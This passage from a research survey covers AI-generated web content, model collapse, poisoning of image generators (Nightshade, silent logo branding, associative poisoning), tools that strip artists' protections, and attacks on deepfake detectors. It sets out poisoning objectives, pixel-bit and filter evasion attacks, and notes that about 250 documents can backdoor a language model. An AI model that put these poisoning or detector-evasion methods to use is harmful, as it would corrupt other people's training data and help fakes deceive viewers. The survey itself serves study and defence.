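*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026 by Common Crawl, the public web archive. It estimates that a language model had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

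The share varied widely around this average. It was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. For .com addresses it was 29.5%, compared with about 6% for .edu and .gov. It was 11.6% among the few hundred sites with the most important incoming links and 27.5% among the least connected. A developer who gives extra weight to universities, governments and well-linked sites would therefore train on a smaller share of generated text than the average.

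The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, using the same main detector as Visokay and colleagues. Pew counted the pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for its errors, but this can't explain most of the gap. The detector caught 72.5% of fully generated English text on benchmarks. If it did as well on Pew's sample, the true share would be about 14%, still less than half of Visokay and colleagues' 32.8%.

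Part of the remaining difference may come from the detector's settings. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which contain almost no generated text. Pew's flagged about 1% of its early pages, so it probably also missed more generated text. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The share for English is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, though both studies show it rising.

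Studies of new pages give higher figures because they leave out everything written before chatbots existed. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), Dolezal, Alam and colleagues classified roughly 35% of English-language websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The Pew Research Center also found 35% for pages published after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to its notes on method, and those may not be typical. The marketing agency Graphite found that the share of news articles, blog posts and lists that were mainly AI-generated had stayed near 50% for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

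There is some evidence that generated text is less varied. Dolezal and colleagues found that average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among AI-generated or AI-assisted web pages than among other pages. They found no significant sign that the spread of such text had made the web less accurate or its style more uniform.

The blogger Robert Kneschke counted 313 million AI images on Adobe Stock, a picture library, in April 2025, up from 8.5 million two years earlier. That was almost half of the library, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified about 12% of images and about 1% of texts in election posts on X as AI-generated. These figures each cover a single site, so they are weak evidence about the web as a whole. Dolezal and colleagues say web-wide studies of other media are urgently needed.

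### Mixed and filtered training data

Most experiments with image generators also suggest that including real data prevents the worst degradation. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly retrained a diffusion model on a mixture of its own output and new real data. The output stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was real. However, the experiment used artificial points in ten dimensions, which are far simpler than photographs.

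Real data may help even when its share keeps falling. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) sets out a test with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, in which each round adds generated pictures and real ones not used before to a growing pool. Any steady supply of real pictures is expected to bring the model close to the quality it would reach on 45,000 real ones. Without new real pictures, its error should level off.

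Developers could also select which generated items to train on. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes collapse in image diffusion models as a shift from generating new images to reproducing the training images. It reports that selecting training data by entropy, a measure of variety, improves originality and image quality. But according to *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), nobody has thoroughly evaluated how well such filtering works.

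Filtering out generated text with a detector would only partly solve the problem. By Visokay and colleagues' figures, a filter that caught 72.5% of generated English pages and wrongly discarded 4.5% of human-written ones would cut the generated share from 32.8% to about 12%. The filter would help less in other languages, where the detector caught only 36% of generated text. Shumailov and colleagues instead recommend preserving access to the original data and having AI companies share information about what their models produced.

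Even the mixed-data experiments usually study one model that learns from its own output, but the web contains the output of many models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that few researchers have studied the long-term effects of models learning from one another. Different models might fill one another's gaps, or they might have the same gaps because they learned from similar data.

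### Why the two defences don't fit

Generated content damages models through its share of the training data and through repetition over several generations of models. Deliberate poisoning can work with far less, because the attacker chooses the content to produce a particular result, and 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. The same number of generated pages, with no common purpose, would make no noticeable difference to a large corpus. A filter that looks for suspicious documents will find little, because each page may be accurate and well written. The problem is that the collection as a whole no longer contains some rare material.

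Differential privacy limits the influence of any single record, which gives no useful protection when a quarter of all pages are generated. Suppose DP-SGD clips each page's gradient to length 1 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single page contributes at most 1 in any direction, which the noise hides. But if a batch contains 1,000 generated pages that push the model in the same direction, they can contribute up to 1,000, and the noise hardly matters. Private training therefore keeps the patterns that generated pages share but may lose a fact found on only one or two human pages. It could even speed up the loss of rare content.

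Adversarial training doesn't suit this problem either. A generated page isn't a slightly altered copy of a real page with a known correct answer, so there is no perturbation for the budget ρ to limit. The method also modifies only examples in the training set. If the training pictures no longer include people with glasses, searching for tiny harmful changes to the remaining pictures won't bring them back.

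These objections follow from how the two methods work, but experiments are needed to measure the effects. Training with differential privacy is especially worth testing, because a developer might adopt it to protect people in the data and lose rare content as a result.

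## Altered images that disrupt image generators

Artists who object to AI companies training on their work can alter their pictures before posting them. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, can change a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but an image generator training on it processes it much like a picture of a cat. Because the picture is still captioned as a dog, a generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when users ask for dogs. This is data poisoning, although the artists who do it regard it as self-defence.

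### How Nightshade alters a picture

Most open image generators are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses each picture into features, and the model removes noise from those features instead of from the pixels. A change to the pixels that people hardly notice can greatly change the features the model learns from.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, start with real dog pictures whose captions are especially close in meaning to the word "dog". They then ask an open generator for "a photo of a cat" and pair each dog with one of the resulting cats. For each pair, they search for the change d to the dog picture that minimises

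‖F(x + d) − F(x_a)‖² + α × max(‖d‖ − ρ, 0).

Here x is the dog picture, x_a the generated cat, and F the part of the generator that extracts features. The first term shrinks as the dog's features approach the cat's. The second, weighted by α, penalizes visible changes. In it, ‖d‖ is the size of the change as measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. The perturbation budget ρ was set at 0.07, so a change of 0.06 adds no penalty and a change of 0.09 adds 0.02α to the total. The search took 500 steps and about a minute and a half per picture on one graphics card.

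This adapts feature collision, an older technique for poisoning classifiers, to a generator. Using generated pictures of cats makes it more efficient. Real pictures vary in pose, background and quality, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. Generated ones show typical cats, so they all push the model in the same direction.

Shan and colleagues first tried putting dog captions on cat pictures. This also works, but it takes many more pictures than Nightshade and is easy to detect with software that developers already use to score how well a caption fits its picture. When set to wrongly flag 10% of clean pairs, this software caught 89% of the mislabelled pictures but only 47% of the Nightshade ones, because it extracts features differently from a generator and so mostly still recognised the dog.

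### Why about a hundred pictures can be enough

A generator may train on hundreds of millions of pictures, but only a small share of them show any given concept. Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions, or 0.04% of the total. A poisoner who wants to corrupt one concept therefore only has to outweigh the pictures of that concept and closely related ones.

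The researchers attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles). They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also updated three existing models (Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) with 100,000 new pictures each, as developers often do. They asked the poisoned models for 1,000 pictures of each concept and had a classifier identify what the pictures showed. An attack counted as a success when the classifier identified something other than the requested concept, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models.

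The attack success rate was 70% to 80% with 50 poisoned pictures and above 84% for all four models with 200. Generated pictures that still showed the right thing were often unusable, such as a dog with six legs. The paper's summary claims complete control of a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL with fewer than 100 poisoned pictures, but the results don't support a claim that strong. In one of the paper's own tests on that model, the success rate with 100 poisoned pictures was 85%.

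The poisoned pictures also competed with fewer clean ones than the size of the original training sets suggests. Stable Diffusion XL had been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, but the update contained only 100,000. If about 0.1% of those showed dogs, the share Shan and colleagues give for the word "dog", the update contained only about 100 clean dog pictures, no more than the number of poisoned ones.

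For the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures of related things, averaging about 2% of that number. In LAION-Aesthetic, about 624,000 pictures have captions related to "dragon", so by this rule an attacker would need about 12,500 poisoned pictures of dragons, far more than 100. This estimate is an extrapolation, since the researchers trained nothing of that size from scratch. A large group of artists could still easily produce that many.

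Souly and colleagues found no such increase for their language-model backdoors, probably because the backdoors relied on a rare trigger. Nightshade targets everyday words such as "dragon", so every clean picture of a dragon in the training data weakens the poison's effect.

### Effects beyond the chosen word

The damage from poisoning spreads to related concepts, so a developer can't avoid it by silently replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' requests. Against Stable Diffusion XL, 100 poisoned pictures gave an attack success rate of 76% for the concepts closest in meaning to the target, 69% for slightly more distant ones, and 22% for those further away. The rate for unrelated concepts was 5%, no worse than in a clean model. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled requests for paintings by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, whose name the attack did not target, but it did not affect requests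 for Van Gogh's style.

Poisoning many different concepts can ruin a model altogether. The researchers poisoned 250 concepts in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each and measured image quality with FID, a score that compares generated pictures as a group with real ones and is lower for better pictures. FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. A generator from 2017 scores 35.5, and pure noise scores 49.4. But few outsiders could poison as large a share of a web crawl as this attack might require. Its 25,000 poisoned pictures would be a fifth of the training data if the update still held 100,000 clean ones.

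The attacker has to get captioned pictures into the training data, usually by posting them where a crawler will find them. Computing the changes to the pictures requires a copy of some open generator, but not access to the developer's own model. When Shan and colleagues prepared 200 poisoned pictures with one model and used them against a different one, the attack succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. Later training on clean data weakened the attack only slowly. A version of Stable Diffusion 2 poisoned with 500 pictures still gave wrong results 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

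Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as a way to enforce artists' wishes. Websites can ask crawlers to stay away, but developers can ignore the request, and outsiders cannot check whether they have. If scraped pictures might damage a model, developers have a reason to license clean ones instead. Artists downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days. Nightshade makes unauthorised training riskier, but it does not stop someone from imitating an artist with a model that has already been trained.

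### Protecting an artist's style or a person's face

Several of the same researchers had already built a tool against style imitation. People often copy a living artist's style by fine-tuning an open model on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023) describes how artists can add a faint "cloak" to their work so that a model fine-tuned on it learns and produces a recognisably different style. Mist, another group's tool, works similarly. Like Nightshade, both change the features that the encoder computes, but they are designed for cases where most or all of the training pictures are cloaked. When Shan and colleagues tried Glaze's method as poison for a general model, they needed about 800 pictures per concept.

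Sexual deepfakes often come from the same kind of fine-tuning, on photographs of a person instead of an artist's paintings. *Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) alters the photographs to disrupt DreamBooth, a popular method for this fine-tuning. It targets the denoiser rather than the encoder. The denoiser estimates the noise in a picture's features, and the alterations make that estimate as wrong as possible, so a model fine-tuned on the photographs produces poor likenesses.

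The protection works best when the person making the deepfake has no clean photographs. In a test with four photographs, it still worked when two were unaltered but was weaker when more than two were. This is a serious limitation because most people appear in old photographs and in pictures friends have posted. The paper suggests that social networks could alter every photograph automatically, with lawmakers' support.

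Neither tool was designed for cases like the Grok episode, in which users edited a single photograph without training a model. Hadi Salman and colleagues at MIT built PhotoGuard for such cases in 2023. Its simpler version alters a photograph so that the encoder produces features unlike those of the original, which gives the editing model little usable information about the picture. Another version, which needs more computation, looks for a change that spoils the final output of the whole editing process. Salman and colleagues also argued that the companies that develop image models, rather than individuals, should provide this protection and keep it working with later models.

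| Tool | What it is meant to disrupt | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Training or updating a general model | The encoder's features, which then no longer match the caption |
| Glaze and Mist | Fine-tuning on an artist's work | The encoder's features |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Fine-tuning on a person's photographs | The denoiser |
| PhotoGuard | Editing one photograph | The encoder's features, or the whole editing process |

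### How well the protections hold up

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against attempts to get round them. They protected 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, treated the protected pictures with ordinary image-processing tools, and then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Most of the image-processing tools predated the protections.

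Human raters then compared pairs of generated pictures, one from a model fine-tuned on an artist's protected art and the other from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected art. They chose the picture that looked better or matched the artist's style more closely. Raters would pick the picture from the model fine-tuned on protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

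With the best treatment, the median across artists was above 40% for all three tools. That treatment worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary artists (43.5%). This matters because the Glaze team had criticised an earlier attack, IMPRESS, for working poorly on contemporary artists and for relying on automatic scores instead of human judgement.

Glaze was weak even when nobody tried to remove it. Raters preferred the picture generated from protected art in 30% of comparisons, although the Glaze team's tests implied 10% at most. These comparisons used slightly different fine-tuning software and settings from the Glaze team's tests. Artists can't choose which software an imitator uses, so they can't rely on a protection that depends on such details.

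A rate just above 40% is below 50%, so the protections still had some effect. Hönig and colleagues say that imitations of protected art became indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art when the imitator could choose the best result from four methods. That comparison favours the imitator, because the unprotected model produced only one version of each picture, but a real imitator could do the same. The raters were online workers rather than artists, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Customers aren't usually artists either, so the raters' opinions are a reasonable guide to whether imitations could take an artist's business.

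Hönig and colleagues think the weakness isn't limited to these particular protection tools, because the artist always has to act first. Once somebody has downloaded a picture, the artist can't update its protection, and an archive may keep the old version even if the artist replaces the one on their own website. The imitator can wait for better tools and needs only one that works, so the protection has to withstand all of them, including those not yet invented.

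The Glaze and Mist developers released new versions after the user study ended, but Hönig and colleagues found that these failed as well. They had told the developers about their results before publishing them, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific methods in the study. The update helps artists with work they post afterwards, but pictures with the older cloak remain as exposed as before.

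### Detecting and cleaning protected pictures

With Nightshade, the opponent is instead a developer who wants to keep poisoned pictures out of a large dataset. Shan and colleagues tested several filters, including one that flags pictures on which a clean model makes unusually large errors. It caught 47% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged pictures lowered the attack success rate by less than five percentage points, because 159 of the 300 poisoned pictures remained. Writing new captions for every picture also made little difference, because the captioning software still labeled the poisoned pictures as dogs.

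Those filters were all general methods, but *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) introduced one specifically for altered pictures. Anyone can run the protection tools, so the researchers made as many examples as they needed and trained a model to recognise the changes. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and it could then remove the changes. It also worked on Glaze and other tools. Artists have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page. On the same page, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, says the team wants to work with artists on stronger protections.

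Shan and colleagues had anticipated that someone might build a good detector. They argued that Nightshade would then act as a "do-not-train" label, because developers would discard the pictures they found. That would satisfy an artist who only wants to be left out of the training data. But LightShed can also clean the pictures, so a developer willing to ignore an artist's written objection could train on them anyway, with the model protected from poisoning and the artist no longer protected from the model.

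Newer image generators have made removing these protections even easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, cleaned protected pictures with ready-made models, including FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, without adapting the models to any particular protection. They tested this on UnGANable, among other protections, which alters photographs of faces so that GAN-based deepfake software can't reconstruct the person. They started with faces that UnGANable protected completely. After they cleaned these with Stable Diffusion 3, the deepfake software reproduced a recognisable likeness of 77.8% of them. The figure was 63% with the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, and also 63% when they simply blurred the pictures.

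Pleimling and colleagues tested their cleaning method against Mist on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings. When they fine-tuned a model on the uncleaned paintings, an image classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely artists for 1.3% of the model's pictures. Cleaning raised this to 74.6%, compared with 48.2% for a method that other researchers had designed for the purpose. The classifier still ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the pictures, so the imitation was far from perfect. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to redesign two protections to withstand their method, and failed both times.

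These results fit the argument that imitators gain the advantage over time, because the more capable models were generally better at removing the changes. However, while the cleaning tools were recent, the generators used on the cleaned pictures were much older. StyleGAN2, which reconstructed the faces, dates from 2020, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the researchers fine-tuned on the paintings, dates from 2022. The tests are therefore weak evidence about whether a protection left in place would still disrupt a generator released in 2026.

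### Hidden logos

Poisoners can also alter pictures for their own benefit. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that wants its logo to appear in other people's generated pictures. The company inserts the logo into a popular collection of high-quality images and shares the altered collection on a site where people look for training data. When someone fine-tunes a generator on it and later asks for a backpack on a sunny hill, the backpack carries the logo. A hate symbol could spread in the same way.

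The attack needs no trigger and doesn't change the captions. It works because image generators tend to reproduce anything that recurs in their training pictures but is missing from the captions. Jang and colleagues first demonstrated this with a toy that appeared in every training picture but in no caption. The fine-tuned model put the toy in every picture they asked for, including a campfire scene.

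Custom software inserts the logos by finding a natural place for one in each picture, such as the front of a shirt, and blending it into the surrounding style. People who checked a mix of original and altered pictures rarely noticed the manipulation. GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures only slightly more often than the originals. Tools that clean up Nightshade or Glaze would probably leave the logo in place because it is a visible part of the scene and not a faint pattern.

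The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or training software, but must control much of the dataset. When every picture in one collection carried the logo, it appeared in 45% of the pictures that the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL generated. This fell to 26% when half the pictures carried it, and to 10.5% when a quarter did. An attacker could not expect to poison that much of a dataset by posting pictures and waiting for a crawler to collect them. Targeting only one kind of object takes far fewer poisoned pictures. When the logo was added only to backpacks, poisoning 5% of the collection put it on 48.5% of generated backpacks.

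The logo can also spread between models. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures generated by the poisoned one, the second model drew the logo too. Generated pictures end up in later training sets, so the attacker might reach people who never downloaded the original collection.

Checking pictures one at a time misses this attack, because a logo on one shirt is not unusual. Jang and colleagues had more success when they showed GPT-4o several pictures together and asked what they had in common. Once the model had detected the logo in one picture, it consistently found the logo in the others. They did not develop this into a practical filter, because running such a large model on an entire dataset would take too much computation.

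### False associations

Looking for something that appears too often would not help against an attack that leaves every frequency unchanged. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, change which features occur together. For two features that are either present (1) or absent (0), they write the shares of the four combinations as P₀₀, P₀₁, P₁₀ and P₁₁. The attack turns these into

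P₀₀ + e, P₀₁ − e, P₁₀ − e and P₁₁ + e,

where e is the strength of the poisoning.

Suppose that half the people in 1,000 portraits are smiling and half wear glasses, and that the two features are unrelated, so there are 250 portraits of each combination. The attacker adds glasses to 100 of the smiling people who don't have them, and removes glasses from 100 of the unsmiling people who do. There are still 500 smiling people and 500 people with glasses, but now 350 of the smiling people wear glasses, or 70% instead of 50%. The correlation between the two features, which can range from −1 to 1, has risen from 0 to 0.4. A generator that learns from these portraits will tend to put glasses on people who smile.

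Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on a GAN and a diffusion model, using photographs of celebrities and of food. In both generators they could strengthen or weaken the association between chosen features, while each feature stayed about as common and the pictures looked as good as before. The harm would come if someone later used the generated images as data. Medical researchers, for example, sometimes train diagnostic software on generated scans to avoid sharing those of real patients. A false link between a disease and an unrelated feature could carry over into the diagnoses.

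The attacker must know what is in the dataset and be able to change some of it before training, but doesn't need to know anything about the generator. The share they must alter can be large. In general it is at least twice e, and in the portrait example it was 200 of 1,000 pictures. The attack therefore suits someone who publishes the dataset or contributes a lot to it, rather than someone who controls only a few web pages.

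To notice the change, a defender would need to know how often each pair of features should occur together. With 1,000 features there are almost 500,000 pairs, and the attacker may have chosen a feature that nobody has labelled. Mohus and colleagues found no existing defence that deals with this. A published hash would expose an altered copy of a known dataset, but not poisoning by the original publisher.

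## Adversarial training of deepfake detectors

People who make deepfakes can alter them slightly to get past detectors, much as artists alter their pictures to disrupt image generators. To counter this, developers can use adversarial training, which means training a detector on examples altered to fool it. This defence protects viewers and the platforms and identity checks that rely on a detector. It does not change or protect the generative model, and it does little for the person shown in the deepfake.

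### How a fake gets past a detector

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that had seemed unusually reliable. Its developers had trained it on 720,000 pictures, half real and half generated by ProGAN, but it also recognised fakes from ten other generators. Its AUC was 0.97, and stayed above 0.94 on compressed or blurred pictures.

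The researchers first assumed a white-box attacker, who has a full copy of the detector. They changed only the lowest-order bit of a pixel's colour values, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Changing 1% of the pixels made the detector accept half the fakes as real, and changing less than 11% made it accept nearly all of them. When they could change every pixel, the AUC fell to 0.0005, which means the detector rated almost every altered fake as more genuine than almost every real picture. Reversing the detector's outputs wouldn't help, because it would then accept all the unaltered fakes.

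A developer can keep a detector secret, so Carlini and Farid also tried a black-box attack. They trained a weaker detector of their own, with an AUC of 0.85, and altered fakes until it classified them as real. On the same images, the original detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22. Such attacks work on other detectors because detectors trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between real and fake.

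Such small changes work because their effects add up, as in the earlier example of a detector that sums weighted pixel values. If an attacker moves every colour value by ρ in the direction that lowers the detector's score, the score falls by roughly ρ × Σ |g_i|, where g_i is how fast the score rises with the i-th value. The pictures in this study had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total, so even tiny changes could push a fake across the decision boundary between "fake" and "real".

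Deepfake detectors are especially easy to fool. Carlini and Farid fooled one with changes only about a tenth as large as those needed to fool a network trained to recognise everyday objects. This makes sense if a detector relies on traces too faint for people to see, because equally faint changes can hide them. The average change that fooled this detector also had a regular pattern matching the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. The researchers suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had partly learned a compression quirk in its training pictures.

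Later detectors have the same weakness. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, attacked four of them with changes of up to 8/255 to each colour value. Their strongest attack altered pictures to fool several other detectors at once, randomly resizing the pictures while doing so. It lowered the four targets' average AUC from 0.875 to almost zero, and shrinking and compressing the pictures, as social networks do, barely helped the detectors. In a test with 200 pictures, the attack also cut the share of fakes caught by HIVE, a commercial detector, from 99% to 30% at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

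Some newer detectors need no training. They compress and rebuild a picture with part of an image generator, then measure how much the copy differs from the original. The difference is usually smaller for generated pictures than for real ones. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) showed that imperceptible changes to fakes could increase this difference, so that they passed as real. The altered pictures also fooled other detectors built on the same principle.

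### Training a detector on altered pictures

Developers adversarially train a detector by altering the images in each batch so that fakes look more real to it and real pictures look more fake, then training it to label the altered images correctly. Carlini and Farid doubted this would be enough, because adversarial training gives only limited robustness on ordinary image classification, and they considered detecting fakes harder.

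Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, found that adversarial training often ruined the detector. They applied three versions of it to four detectors on two datasets, each with 360,000 real and 360,000 generated pictures. With ordinary training, every detector labelled more than 91% of unaltered pictures correctly. After adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered pictures was below 60% in 17 of the 24 combinations (guessing would give 50%). It stayed above 95% in two others, but projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 still fooled those detectors almost every time. No combination got more than 53% of the pictures right under that attack.

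The same type of network did not collapse when Zhang and colleagues trained it adversarially to tell dogs from cats. A plausible reason is that a dog still looks like a dog after a small change to every pixel, whereas the traces that reveal a fake may be smaller than the perturbation budget. The attack used in training can then erase those traces and leave the detector with nothing to learn from. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the deepfake detector's internal features held almost no information about the correct label at any point in training.

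They were also promoting a rival defence, so they had less reason to look for settings that would make adversarial training work. Their defence reverses the detector's classification when its confidence looks abnormal or changes too much after blurring and cropping. They report that it averaged 92% accuracy under attack on one dataset and 84% on the other. But their adaptive attacks were designed to evade only the confidence check, so an attacker who also accounted for the blurring and cropping might succeed more often.

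Adversarial training doesn't always lead to collapse. *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning* (2024) reports that such training significantly raised a video detector's AUC under attack, even on two datasets the detector wasn't trained on.

Mavali and colleagues started with a detector that combines CLIP, a general-purpose network that turns pictures into features, with a simple classifier. To avoid training a detector adversarially from scratch, they replaced CLIP with versions that other researchers had already trained adversarially, and then trained only the classifier, on ordinary pictures. The table shows the results on 1,500 pictures, before and after their strongest attack with a budget of 8/255. The last two columns give the share of fakes caught when the false-alarm rate is held at 5%.

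| Version of CLIP | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | Fakes caught, unaltered | Fakes caught, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.914 | 0.001 | 65.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with ρ = 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.605 | 62.4% | 16.9% |
| Trained with ρ = 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.722 | 54.4% | 29.7% |

The improvement is large, but Mavali and colleagues assumed an attacker without access to the detector. Zhang and colleagues tested the same design against attackers with full access and the same budget. The detector correctly labelled about 80% of unaltered pictures, but only 2% to 11% of those altered by the two strongest attacks. The defence may therefore help a platform that keeps its detector private, but it would do little for a detector that anyone can download.

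### Fake speech and filters

A limit on changes to each pixel or sound sample only makes sense if attackers stay within it. With fake speech, an attacker can instead use a filter, which makes some frequencies louder and others quieter. The Malafide attack, for example, searches for one short filter that makes a given detector accept many different fakes.

*Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) builds this attack into training. The method adjusts a set of eight filters throughout training to increase the detector's error, while the detector learns to label the filtered speech correctly. For comparison, Alavi trained other detectors on randomly filtered speech and on speech with adversarial noise.

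The table gives equal error rates on a collection of real-world recordings not used in training. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where the percentage of fakes a detector accepts equals the percentage of genuine recordings it rejects, so lower is better. The attacker had full access to each detector and computed a new filter for it.

| Training method | Unfiltered speech | Speech under attack |
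|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 37.2% |
| Random filters | 13.2% | 36.7% |
| Worst-case filters | 13.1% | 27.8% |
| Adversarial noise | 11.5% | 44.9% |

Training with random filters hardly helped, because the attacker chooses the filter that most harms that detector rather than a typical one. Training with adversarial noise made the detector less robust to filters on these recordings, although it had more than halved the error under attack on recordings like those it was trained on. Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, even when a test on familiar data suggests that it does.

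Alavi registered the comparison between random and worst-case filters in advance. Over ten training runs, the average error under attack was 36.7% with random filters and 28.7% with worst-case ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with standard training was exploratory and used only five runs, so chance could explain that gap. An earlier registered study found no advantage for worst-case filters in results averaged over attacks, telephone recordings, compressed speech and real-world recordings.

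A simpler change, to how the final detector is chosen, worked about as well. Developers save copies of a detector during training and keep the one that does best on test data. Alavi chose the copy by its results, including under a brief filter attack, on fakes from speech generators missing from the training data. On another set of unfamiliar fakes, the standard detector chosen this way had an error of 18.3% under attack, compared with 19.5% for the detector trained on worst-case filters. On unfiltered speech, the errors were 5.1% and 10.5% respectively. These figures come from only three runs, but they suggest that part of the standard detector's weakness comes from fitting it too closely to familiar fakes.

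### Fakes from new generators

A detector can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it, if a new generator leaves different traces from those the detector has learned or if people edit and share fakes in ways its training data didn't include. Adversarial training is not designed for this problem, because the new fakes are not slightly altered copies of old ones.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, either on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free detection service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Open-source detectors' AUC was an average of 50% lower on this video, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images than on older academic datasets. One video detector fell from 0.96 to 0.63, and an audio detector from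 1.00 to 0.58.

The researchers then trained the open-source detectors further on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. The best AUC rose to 0.82 for video, 0.92 for audio and 0.73 for images. The best commercial detectors were right 78% of the time on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The 89% for audio may be too high, because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label recordings whose origin they couldn't trace. The collection is probably harder to classify than an ordinary social media feed, since people tended to submit items they couldn't judge for themselves.

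Even after the extra training, background music lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18 percentage points and made them miss many more fakes. Someone can therefore evade a detector by adding a soundtrack, without calculating gradients.

The problem has continued with newer generators. *DF26* (2026) tests video detectors on generators they haven't seen. Two detectors with AUCs of 0.943 and 0.923 on an earlier benchmark scored 0.498 and 0.631 on the new videos, so one did no better than guessing. Results vary widely between detectors, though. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that many image detectors were right less than 55% of the time on unfamiliar generators, while the best reached 93.9%.

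Adversarial training can help here if the altered examples are of the right kind. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) altered the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, rather than the finished pixels. They kept the text prompt fixed and adjusted the noise until the detector classified the resulting picture as real. The generator could have produced each of these pictures anyway, so they still carry its usual traces. The researchers made 6,000 of them with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added them to the training data as fakes.

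The researchers tested a CLIP-based detector on pictures from eight generators, including the one used in training. Training on pictures made by changing the generator's starting noise raised average accuracy from 79.2% to 94.6%, while training on pictures altered at the pixel level raised it only to between 81.8% and 83.5%. Part of the larger gain may have come from adjusting CLIP itself, which the researchers had not done in the original detector. When they retrained only the final layer, accuracy rose by about five points. The pixel-level versions also adjusted CLIP, so they are a fairer comparison than the original detector, and changing the starting noise worked clearly better than they did.

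With the same method, another type of detector, ResNet50, did 15 percentage points worse on the generator it was trained on, although its average across all eight generators rose by four points. Even the best detector labelled only 66% of images correctly in a collection of particularly convincing ones from the web, and it caught just 34% of the fakes. In Alavi's experiments, worst-case filters slightly increased the error on unfiltered real-world speech. The evidence doesn't support using adversarial training as a general remedy for new generators, and collecting recent fakes is a more direct remedy.

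### False alarms when fakes are rare

As noted earlier, most of a good detector's warnings can be wrong when fakes are rare, so a small loss of accuracy can matter a great deal. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 items are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fakes, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 genuine items. Only 950 of its 5,900 warnings are correct, or about 16%. In general, the share of warnings that are correct is

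pt / (pt + (1 − p)a),

where p is the share of items that are fake, t the share of fakes caught and a the false-alarm rate.

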